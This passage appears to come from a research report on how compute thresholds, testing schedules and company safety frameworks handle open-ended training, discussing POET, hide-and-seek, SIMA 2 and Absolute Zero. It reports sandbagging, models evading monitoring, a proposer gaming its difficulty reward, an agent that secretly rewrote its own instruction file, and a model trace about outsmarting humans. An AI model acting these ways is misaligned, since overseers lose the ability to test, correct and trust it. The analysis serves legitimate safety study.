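The developer also has to estimate $m$, usually from scores on broad tests, which barely change when a model gains one narrow skill. If a model's success rate rises from 10% to 80% on one of fifty equally weighted tests, its average rises by only 1.4 percentage points. A broad gain is easier to detect. Heim and Koessler cite post-training improvements worth at least a fivefold increase in compute. A developer that measured such a gain correctly would have to test again under a fourfold rule, even if the phase used very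 little compute.

A developer that counted only raw compute would miss even the broad gain. The 30-billion-parameter model from the discussion of legal thresholds would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at 2.8 times its original compute, which is too small an increase to require a test under a fourfold rule.

### How often companies promise to test

Few companies have promised to test on a schedule that an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 100% on testing frequency because it alone set intervals in both time and compute. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

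These scores measure written promises, so a company that tests constantly but does not commit to it in writing would score poorly. They do not show whether a testing interval is short enough. Anthropic's perfect score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, has some evidence of how quickly a test result can go out of date. It tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same practice computer network, which the model had to break through. The earlier checkpoint broke all the way through in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

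With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally able, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. Also, neither checkpoint is known to come from an open-ended run. But the comparison shows why testers should record which checkpoint they tested, not just which model. A system that keeps training on its own tasks might produce many checkpoints between two tests, and the developer would have no scores for them.

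### Anthropic's change of approach

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risks at acceptable levels. It dropped that unconditional promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone.

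Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some merit for the industry as a whole, but acting on it makes it less certain that a test result will lead to a safeguard. A high score now leads to a risk analysis, which may conclude that Anthropic should go ahead.

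Version 3.0 also introduced two documents. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards, and explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though it says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

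The change has both advantages and drawbacks for open-ended runs. A Risk Report can include evidence that no standard test would produce, and it must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That phrase could describe a system that sets its own problems, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would count a model still in training as deployed. If Anthropic found that an internal model posed significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated R&D than any it had already analysed in public, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis. That period starts at the finding, though the model could have acquired the skill long before then.

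Anthropic has replaced the old multiple of four with the phrase "significantly more capable", which has no number. This could be an improvement if Anthropic interprets it sensibly, because the fourfold rule could miss a sudden gain from a small amount of training. But an outsider can no longer work out when a test is due. A model with one new dangerous skill might also not seem significantly more capable overall.

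The roadmap's goals can change quickly. One was to audit the behaviour of certain internal models within "a reasonable period" of their deployment, though the executive in charge of the policy could allow temporary use before the audit was finished. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired this goal on 19 October 2026 while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best. The company still reports alignment assessments of its models.

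Under the same goal, Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. It no longer does this routinely because the check found nothing its existing reviews had missed. That seems a reasonable justification for data people have already looked at, but it would be weaker in a run where the system writes the tasks, since a sample might be the only part anyone reads.

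### A skill that nobody has described

A testing schedule helps only if some test covers the new skill. OpenAI tracks a skill only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means roughly that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools.

OpenAI has good reason to be selective, because each danger it tracks needs a threat model, expert testers and safeguards that it can put in place when tests reveal the danger. A company that tried to track every conceivable harm probably wouldn't prepare well for any of them.

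Suppose a system trains itself on simulated supply chains. It invents puzzles about ports, warehouses and delivery times, and discovers that a few hundred small, ordinary-looking orders can bring a large port to a standstill. A person who used this trick on several ports at once could interrupt a country's food supply. The harm could be severe and perhaps net new. But nobody can call it plausible before somebody has thought of it, or measure it without a test, so even a very dangerous skill can fail two of the five criteria because it is unfamiliar.

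OpenAI has a second list, called "research categories", for dangers that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracked categories. In April 2025, the list contained long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI develops threat models and tests for these dangers, but the High and Critical thresholds apply only to tracked categories. If an engineer noticed the port trick, OpenAI could make it a research category and later track it. Until it was tracked, no threshold in the framework would require a safeguard, although OpenAI could choose to add one.

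Sandbagging fits awkwardly on the second list, because a model that deliberately fails tests could make the results for every tracked category unreliable. OpenAI's governance framework partly covers this problem in its levels for loss of control, which describe models that can recognise a test or evade monitoring, though OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory.

The other companies offer no better answer in their written policies. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on committing to look for entirely new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that red-teaming (having experts try to make a model misbehave) might reveal such risks, but neither describes a process designed to find them. Meta scored 75% for its plan for handling a new risk after discovering it, because it promises to design new tests. However, its process starts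 only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end.

The EU Code is stronger here because it asks signatories to include open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model for unexpected behaviour as well as scoring it on set tasks. A tester might ask the supply-chain system what it had been practising and discover the port trick. That would depend on the tester's time and curiosity, but someone would at least be looking for such behaviour. Researchers have also begun using models to write tests, which could widen the search.

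### The American executive order

*Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability test to decide which models the government should examine. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and codebreaking, decides which models qualify.

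Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

This design avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it could cover a small model that had taught itself to break into networks, however little compute it had used. Keeping the test secret may also help, since a system is less likely to inflate its score by practising similar tasks if its developers have never seen the test. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test measures the right things.

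The order's narrow focus is a bigger problem, because even a perfect cyber benchmark would miss the port trick, which involves no hacking. The 30-day review also comes late for a system that can act while it trains, since it is required before release to partners but not before the developer's own use. If the developer kept training during the review, the released version might differ from the one the government had examined.

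The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies similar gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that the administration has used stronger methods elsewhere, such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

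### What a failed test proves

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that tests, even well-timed tests of the right skill, can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

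Suppose that testers try several methods and get a score $s_i$ from each. The model's real ability $a$, measured on the same scale, satisfies

$$a \geq \max_i s_i.$$

Another method can only raise the right-hand side. No number of failures gives a figure that $a$ cannot exceed.

The gap can be large. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in the original version of a cybersecurity benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning the code and tools that turn a model into an agent, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The weights had not changed, so no compute threshold or testing interval based on training would have detected the difference.

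Testing for precursors has similar problems. The dangerous skill may appear at the same time as the precursor, or so soon after it that no test falls in between. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system able to learn new skills by itself no longer has a fixed set of capabilities to measure. This is true of open-ended runs, so any list of precursors is a guess about what the system will practise.

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish misuse from harm that a model causes by itself. To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. This is possible in principle if testers have better access than attackers and nobody steals the weights, though they think current tests fall short. An autonomous system does not need a human to draw out its abilities, so it might use skills that the testers never found.

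One response is to leave room for error. OpenAI says it treats a single round of testing as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", and it adds safety margins. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This shifts the burden of proof, since an unclear result leads to safeguards.

How long a margin lasts depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose a score of 80% marks real danger and the developer acts at 50%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. If a model scores just under 50% and the testers' methods understate its score by 10 points, about 20 points remain for whatever it learns before the next test. At 1.5 points a week, those 20 points last about 13 weeks, so a three-month interval is just short enough. At 5 points a week, they last four weeks. A developer can estimate this rate from past models if training methods stay similar,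 but an open-ended system may start learning faster when it discovers a productive kind of practice. A testing error of 66 points, as large as the one Naptime exposed, would use up the whole margin before the model learned anything more.

Testers can also work harder to bring out a model's abilities, such as by removing its safety training or fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining its methods for this, but five companies scored zero. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning may expose a hidden skill if people have examples to train on. There are no examples of a skill that nobody has described. However, the developer of an open-ended run can save the tasks the system set itself. Testers who read them would at least know what the model had practised, although billions of attempts are far too many to read without help from other models.

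The most promising way to handle unfamiliar skills is to test for broad abilities that many dangers would require, such as working alone for long periods or doing original research. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for AI R&D. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if compute and algorithmic improvements had been increasing effective compute ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

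Neither condition requires anyone to name the skill behind the change, so a surprising discovery about how to train models could trigger the threshold. But both conditions are hard to meet. The port trick would meet neither, and a model could become dangerous in many other ways long before it could replace a company's entire research staff. A lower threshold for autonomy or research skill would give earlier warning, and Anthropic suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, so crossing it would have to prompt a closer look at what the model had been practising before any step as drastic as a pause.

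## POET and hide-and-seek: skills that nobody planned

The port trick is a made-up example, but much simpler systems have learned skills that their designers did not foresee. Two 2019 experiments are an early source of the worry about open-ended training. Both trained small neural networks in simulated worlds, where an unexpected skill could do no harm.

### Courses and walkers that develop together

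In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber's AI laboratory describe an algorithm that generates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A neural network with about 2,800 adjustable weights controls each walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. The researchers count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

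A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a course whose walker scores at least 200 and randomly alters the obstacles, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps. It keeps the new course only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there. Below 50 the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy. Among the courses that pass, POET favours those least like the ones it has already produced.

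2. It trains each walker on its own course. The training algorithm tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards the copies that score best.

3. Every so often, it tries each walker on all the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

Exchanging walkers between courses can help in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along on its knees, which works well enough there. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it never stood up when trained for 3,000 iterations without any exchanges.

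Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed this roundabout route by training new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved. Over five attempts on each, the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

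In a second comparison, the researchers trained the new walkers on a prepared series of courses that got gradually harder, from flat ground to the target, with as much training as POET had used to get there. These walkers often solved the easiest of three classes of difficult course but fell well short on the other two. POET itself solved no courses in the hardest class when the researchers switched off the exchanges.

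These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose the target courses from among those it had already solved. They show that POET solved courses that direct training could not, but they don't show that it could solve a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it could. The result held up in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which used more varied landscapes and added a standard RL algorithm to the comparison. Direct training and training on a prepared series of courses could both solve courses from early in a run, but did far worse on courses from the middle and the end.

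In the first version of POET, the designers had listed every type of obstacle and set its maximum size, so they knew what the hardest possible course would look like. They did not know which courses would appear, in what order, or how the walkers would cross them.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

In the other experiment, the agents made tasks for each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score, and neither team earned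 points for touching a box or a ramp.

Whenever one team found a strategy that worked, the other faced a new problem. The table gives the approximate number of games before each strategy appeared.

| Strategy | Games played | Did the designers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on | Yes |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million | Yes |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million | Yes |
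| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | Yes |
| Seekers ride on boxes ("box surfing") | 380 million | No |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | 458 million | No |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team. Baker and colleagues had thought the progression would end with locking the ramps. Box surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box too. The seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort.

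Someone checking the simulator's rules for this trick could have predicted it, but the people who wrote the rules did not. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

The seekers began box surfing about 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, more than twice as many games as in all the training before that. A long period without new strategies was therefore poor evidence that the agents had finished learning. If a tester had examined the agents when ramp locking appeared and then waited for a fourfold increase in training, as Anthropic's first policy would have allowed, the next test would have come at 440 million games, about 60 million after box surfing began.

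A variant of the game produced a clearer surprise, because its designers were aiming for a particular skill. They scattered food around the arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting it and expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising".

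The researchers also built five tests of memory, counting and construction to measure what the hide-and-seek agents had learned. On one memory task, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. But on the construction tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later ones. Agents that could build a fort in the game learned to build a shelter in a test no faster than untrained agents. First-stage agents did very well at counting, but later ones lost the ability. The researchers had watched the agents at work before designing these tests, yet the tests still missed much of the tool use.

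The experiment used very little compute. If each simulation frame counts as a token, the usual formula gives roughly $10^{18}$ FLOP for the network's 1.6 million parameters and about 110 billion frames. The formula does not fit this kind of network well, but even a figure a thousand times higher would be ten thousand times below the European threshold. An unexpected skill in a simple simulation is much easier to produce than a dangerous skill in the real world, so we can infer little from this about how much compute a dangerous skill would need.

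Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that the result was hardly surprising after AI systems had mastered complex video games. Baker and colleagues expect no more than six strategies in this arena. The variety of the arena limited what the agents could discover. When the team removed the random walls and fixed the number of players, the boxes and the starting positions, only two strategies appeared.

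### The stepping-stone argument

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who both worked on POET, had argued in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that using an ambitious goal to guide a search is often a bad way to reach it. The search may need stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make a later result reachable without resembling it. If it keeps only results that look closer to the goal, it will discard the stepping stones it needs. It may do better to keep many different results and build on them.

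Wang and colleagues repeat two of the book's examples in *Enhanced POET*. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and computers depended on vacuum tubes, which scientists had invented for other purposes. Trying to build a faster abacus would not have led to the computer. The kneeling walker is a small example of the same thing, because it learned a better gait for flat ground by first training on a course full of stumps.

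This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests that rely on precursors as an early warning. If the stepping stones look nothing like the skill they lead to, a model could be one step away from that skill without showing any recognisable warning sign. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also says of newer systems that stepping stones are rarely intuitive and that a fixed measure rarely captures them.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) accepts that objectives often penalise essential stepping stones, but argues that objectives can still be useful. In its robot mazes, the direct route towards the exit leads into dead ends, and searching for new behaviour had already proved more effective than rewarding progress towards the exit. When people also picked out the most promising results, the search became three to four times better again. Human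 judgement about which stepping stones mattered therefore helped, at least in mazes that people could see.

*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) questions whether open-ended search really differs from pursuing goals. When novelty search is used to find a path, it is essentially a variant of a well-known goal-directed algorithm from 1998. The criticism also applies to POET, which trains every walker to score as highly as possible on its current course. In hide-and-seek, the goal never changed. All six strategies helped one team hide or the other seek, so the designers could have said what any new strategy would be for, though not how it would work. A regulator who knew what a system was rewarded for could likewise say what its new strategies would be for.

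### Worlds that a model generates

Newer experiments use large models for some of the work that people did in 2019. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. In one test, the worlds came from Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic environments. The researchers trained the agent in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones. The agent attempted tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and a second model based on Google's Gemini scored the attempts. The agent then trained on its own experience.

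The agent improved on nearly all the training tasks and on most of the tasks in the natural worlds, where it had not trained. This is an important change from hide-and-seek, where skills carried over poorly to other tasks, and from POET, whose walkers tended to specialise in their own courses. A skill that works in unfamiliar surroundings is more useful, and would be more worrying if it were dangerous.

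The test was still modest. It mostly involved navigation, and the agent trained on worlds the researchers had selected. The procedure did not generate harder worlds as the agent improved, unlike POET, which does this with its courses. The researchers present the test as a first step and a possible route to open-ended self-improvement.

The first version of POET described a course with a handful of numbers, and a careful reader might have found box surfing in the hide-and-seek simulator's written rules. A world from a generative model would be harder to inspect because it has no such rules to read. The grader could also lead to surprises, because the agent may find ways to score well without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* argues that imperfect measures of a goal will almost certainly be open to this kind of exploitation, especially when oversight is automated.

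### How long a safety judgement lasts

Sheth and colleagues turn these worries into a general argument about time. They treat safety as a property of everything a system will go on to produce, so a test at one moment cannot settle it. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$, and let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm from the output $A_{t'}$ of a later time $t'$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

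$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The output is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

In words, an output from the near future looks safe, but one from further ahead is too risky.

In one of their examples, an OpenClaw software agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guides its behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. A check on the first day might well have found nothing wrong. Only the instructions changed, so this was not a training run, but it shows how a system can change after it passes a check.

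The formula does not quite capture this kind of failure. Both estimates use $M_t$, the observer's knowledge at the earlier time, so an observer who meets the condition can already see that the later output is too risky. The more worrying case is one where the observer expects the later output to be safe and changes their mind only after seeing it:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \leq \epsilon < R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}).$$

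Neither formula shows that such a failure will happen. The definition of open-endedness does not mention harm, so a system that composed a new kind of melody every day could meet it forever with $h = 0$. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel version of their argument, which uses an output's alignment with human values instead of its risk, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of what humans value. The risk version likewise needs somebody to supply $h$. Sheth and colleagues also accept that open-ended methods can make other systems safer, for instance by generating difficult test cases.

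Hide-and-seek provides some evidence that novelty alone may not produce much skill, because competition drove the agents' tool use. Baker and colleagues trained other agents in a similar arena with no opponents and a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. When these agents had to account for every detail of the arena, they moved around less and hardly used the boxes.

The argument that novelty leads to danger depends on two more premises: that the system can learn harmful skills, and that the observer will not recognise them in time. The first is false for POET, because a walker in a two-dimensional simulation cannot hurt anyone, but it is much more plausible for a language model that can write code and use the internet. Hide-and-seek supports the second, because capable researchers missed something that their own rules allowed.

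Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary RL, in which a fixed reward gives observers some basis for predicting behaviour. A fixed reward does help observers predict the purpose of the behaviour, but hide-and-seek had one too, and its designers still did not foresee box surfing. A developer therefore cannot assume that an early safety judgement will still hold just because the reward stays the same.

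### Forecasting the total instead of the skill

A regulator might reply that it doesn't need to foresee each skill, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. If overall ability grows at a steady rate, a government could estimate when systems will need stricter rules, and compute would be a reasonable measure of progress towards that point.

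POET offers some support for this. In the 2019 experiment, courses in the three difficulty classes took an average of 638, 1,180 and 2,178 iterations to solve, with each class taking about 1.85 times as long as the one below. *Enhanced POET* counts the courses that the system eventually solves and that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker up to that point. This count rose almost linearly for 60,000 iterations, although nobody could have drawn the courses in advance.

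However, the original POET's curve rose similarly at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. No one could have told from the early parts of the two curves which system would keep going, but someone who knew the designs could have guessed, because the original had a limited set of obstacles and was bound to run out. Forecasts of the total are more trustworthy when the forecaster also knows what the system has to work with.

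Small trial runs can mislead as well. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience that the agents learn from in each update. With batches of 32,000 or more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps. With 8,000 or 16,000, they did not learn to do so in the games they were given. A developer who had tried only the smaller sizes might have concluded that the agents could not learn the skill.

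The best-established forecasts for language models come from the scaling laws that Heim and Koessler use to argue for compute thresholds. But even in pretraining, a steady overall improvement can hide a sudden change in one skill. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability $s$, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is $s^{20}$. At $s = 0.8$ it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 0.9 about 12% and at 0.95 about 36%. Someone who measured the individual steps could predict the improvement, but only if they knew which steps to measure. Before anyone had thought of box surfing, there was no reason to test whether a seeker could push itself along while standing on a box.

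Even an accurate forecast of the total number of new skills omits the number that matters most for safety, which is the share that are dangerous. Suppose a run produces 1,000 new skills a month and one skill in 10,000 is dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous skill in a month is then about 9.5%. If the forecast of 1,000 is off by 5%, that chance changes by less than half a percentage point. But if one skill in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is 63%.

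Insurers can estimate the equivalent figure from records of past fires. For an open-ended run, somebody would have to examine a sample of the skills and judge how dangerous each one was. They would need to examine about 30,000 skills, or two and a half years of this run's output, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

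## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own training tasks

The agents in POET and hide-and-seek could practise only what their simulators allowed. A language model that writes its own problems as computer programs can pose almost any task whose answer a computer can check. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters this way, using no practice problems written by people.

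### One model in two roles

In Absolute Zero, a single language model writes problems (as the "proposer") and attempts them (as the "solver"). A Python interpreter supplies the correct answers by running code.

Each problem is built around a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The model can practise on it in three ways:

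- **Deduction:** it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [6] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- **Induction:** it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short hint, and writes the program. Python then tries the new program on further inputs that the model has not seen.

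A training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model reads six of its earlier problems and writes a different one. For induction, it takes a program that it has already written and adds new inputs and a hint.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software module or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the official answer.
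3. The model attempts the new problem eight times, which gives an estimate of its difficulty.
4. The model attempts a batch of problems as the solver, and Python marks the answers.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights towards correct answers and towards proposals that earned a high reward. Both roles share the same weights.

The researchers started the process with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The model then wrote problems about text manipulation, sums within lists and the area of a triangle. The problems became more complex and more varied during training, although neither quality was an explicit part of the reward.

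### What the proposer earns

Let $s$ be the share of the eight attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

| Success rate | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to problems that the model solves only once in eight attempts. These are the hardest problems it can solve at all, though Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

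The reward measures a task's difficulty, not its usefulness. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess among four possible outputs. The solver would succeed about a quarter of the time, however skilled it became. The proposer would earn about 0.65 on average (0.75, minus 0.10 because it earns nothing in the 10% of cases where all eight guesses fail), and the solver would learn nothing. The list of forbidden modules blocks the easiest ways to do this, such as random numbers and ready-made scrambling functions, but a model could write its own scrambling function.

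*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) discusses this weakness in general terms. A proposer can collect the maximum reward without helping the solver if it can set questions that produce its ideal success rate whatever the solver does. The paper therefore advises against running self-play long enough for the proposer to perfect its strategy.

### Scores against models trained on human problems

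The researchers tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. Most of the models below started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or from a version of it specialised for code.

| Starting model | Further training | Curated examples | Code | Maths | Overall |
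|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba's own instruction training | About 1.15 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
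| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder (rule-based version) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the previous best of 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. Among models that started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, the best one trained on human problems scored 1.8 points higher than Absolute Zero. Training on human problems also gave a slightly higher score with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 20.5 against 19.2. Training on self-generated problems was clearly better only for the coding model.

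The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because the models had practised only on code. The coding model gained 15.2 points and the general one 10.9. Models that other teams trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, though most of them started from a version that already did well in the subject and so had less room to improve. The two AceCoder models are a fairer comparison because they started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still well below the 15.2 points that Absolute Zero's coding model gained.

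Larger models gained more. Overall scores rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. Some skills got worse. The general 14-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics, but its score on one coding benchmark fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

The researchers also tried training only the solver, so the proposer never learned to write better problems. The general 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4, which is 1.4 points less than with the full method. Most of its improvement therefore came from practising on the kind of problem it could already write.

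### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama model wrote, while planning a new problem, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report that the model occasionally produced other worrying traces. They conclude that the method still needs human oversight and acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage such a system safely.

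The sentence is weak evidence of a hostile aim. The researchers had asked for a problem that demanded deep reasoning from a "test subject", as part of an IQ test, so the model may only have been restating its assignment in dramatic language. Nobody can tell whether self-play caused such statements without knowing how often the same model wrote them before the training. But the episode shows one benefit of reading what a model writes during a run, because coding or mathematics test scores would not have revealed the sentence.

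### How much compute the run used

The published settings allow a rough upper estimate for the 7-billion-parameter models. Training lasted 500 steps. Each step used 384 responses for learning, 64 for each combination of role and problem type. Half of these were proposed problems, and eight trial attempts at each of those 192 problems added another 1,536 responses. A prompt could have up to 6,144 tokens and a response up to 8,096, for a combined maximum of 14,240.

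At the same costs per token as before ($2N$ FLOP to process it and another $6N$ to learn from it), and with every prompt and response at the maximum length, the total would be

$$C \approx 500 \times 14{,}240 \times (384 \times 8N + 1{,}536 \times 2N) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Half of this goes on estimating how hard the problems are. For the base model, assume 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, the total that Alibaba gives for the Qwen2.5 family. Its pretraining compute was then

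$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The self-play run therefore used at most about 0.04% as much compute as pretraining. The true share was probably lower, since few responses reach the maximum length. If prompt and response together averaged 2,000 tokens, it would be about 0.006%. The estimate leaves out the initial set of problems and some overheads, but these would change the conclusion only if they made the total many times larger.

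### When the gains stop

Nothing in the loop limits how long a model can keep learning, but in practice the gains tend to run out. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 4-billion-parameter model, using a loop modelled on Absolute Zero. The model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

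With the filter on, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%. The model learned quickly for the first 160 steps. Progress then slowed as it revisited stored problems, and stopped after about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the new problems it proposed entered the training pool. Absolute Zero's own runs lasted 500 steps, too few to show whether its models would have stalled for long.

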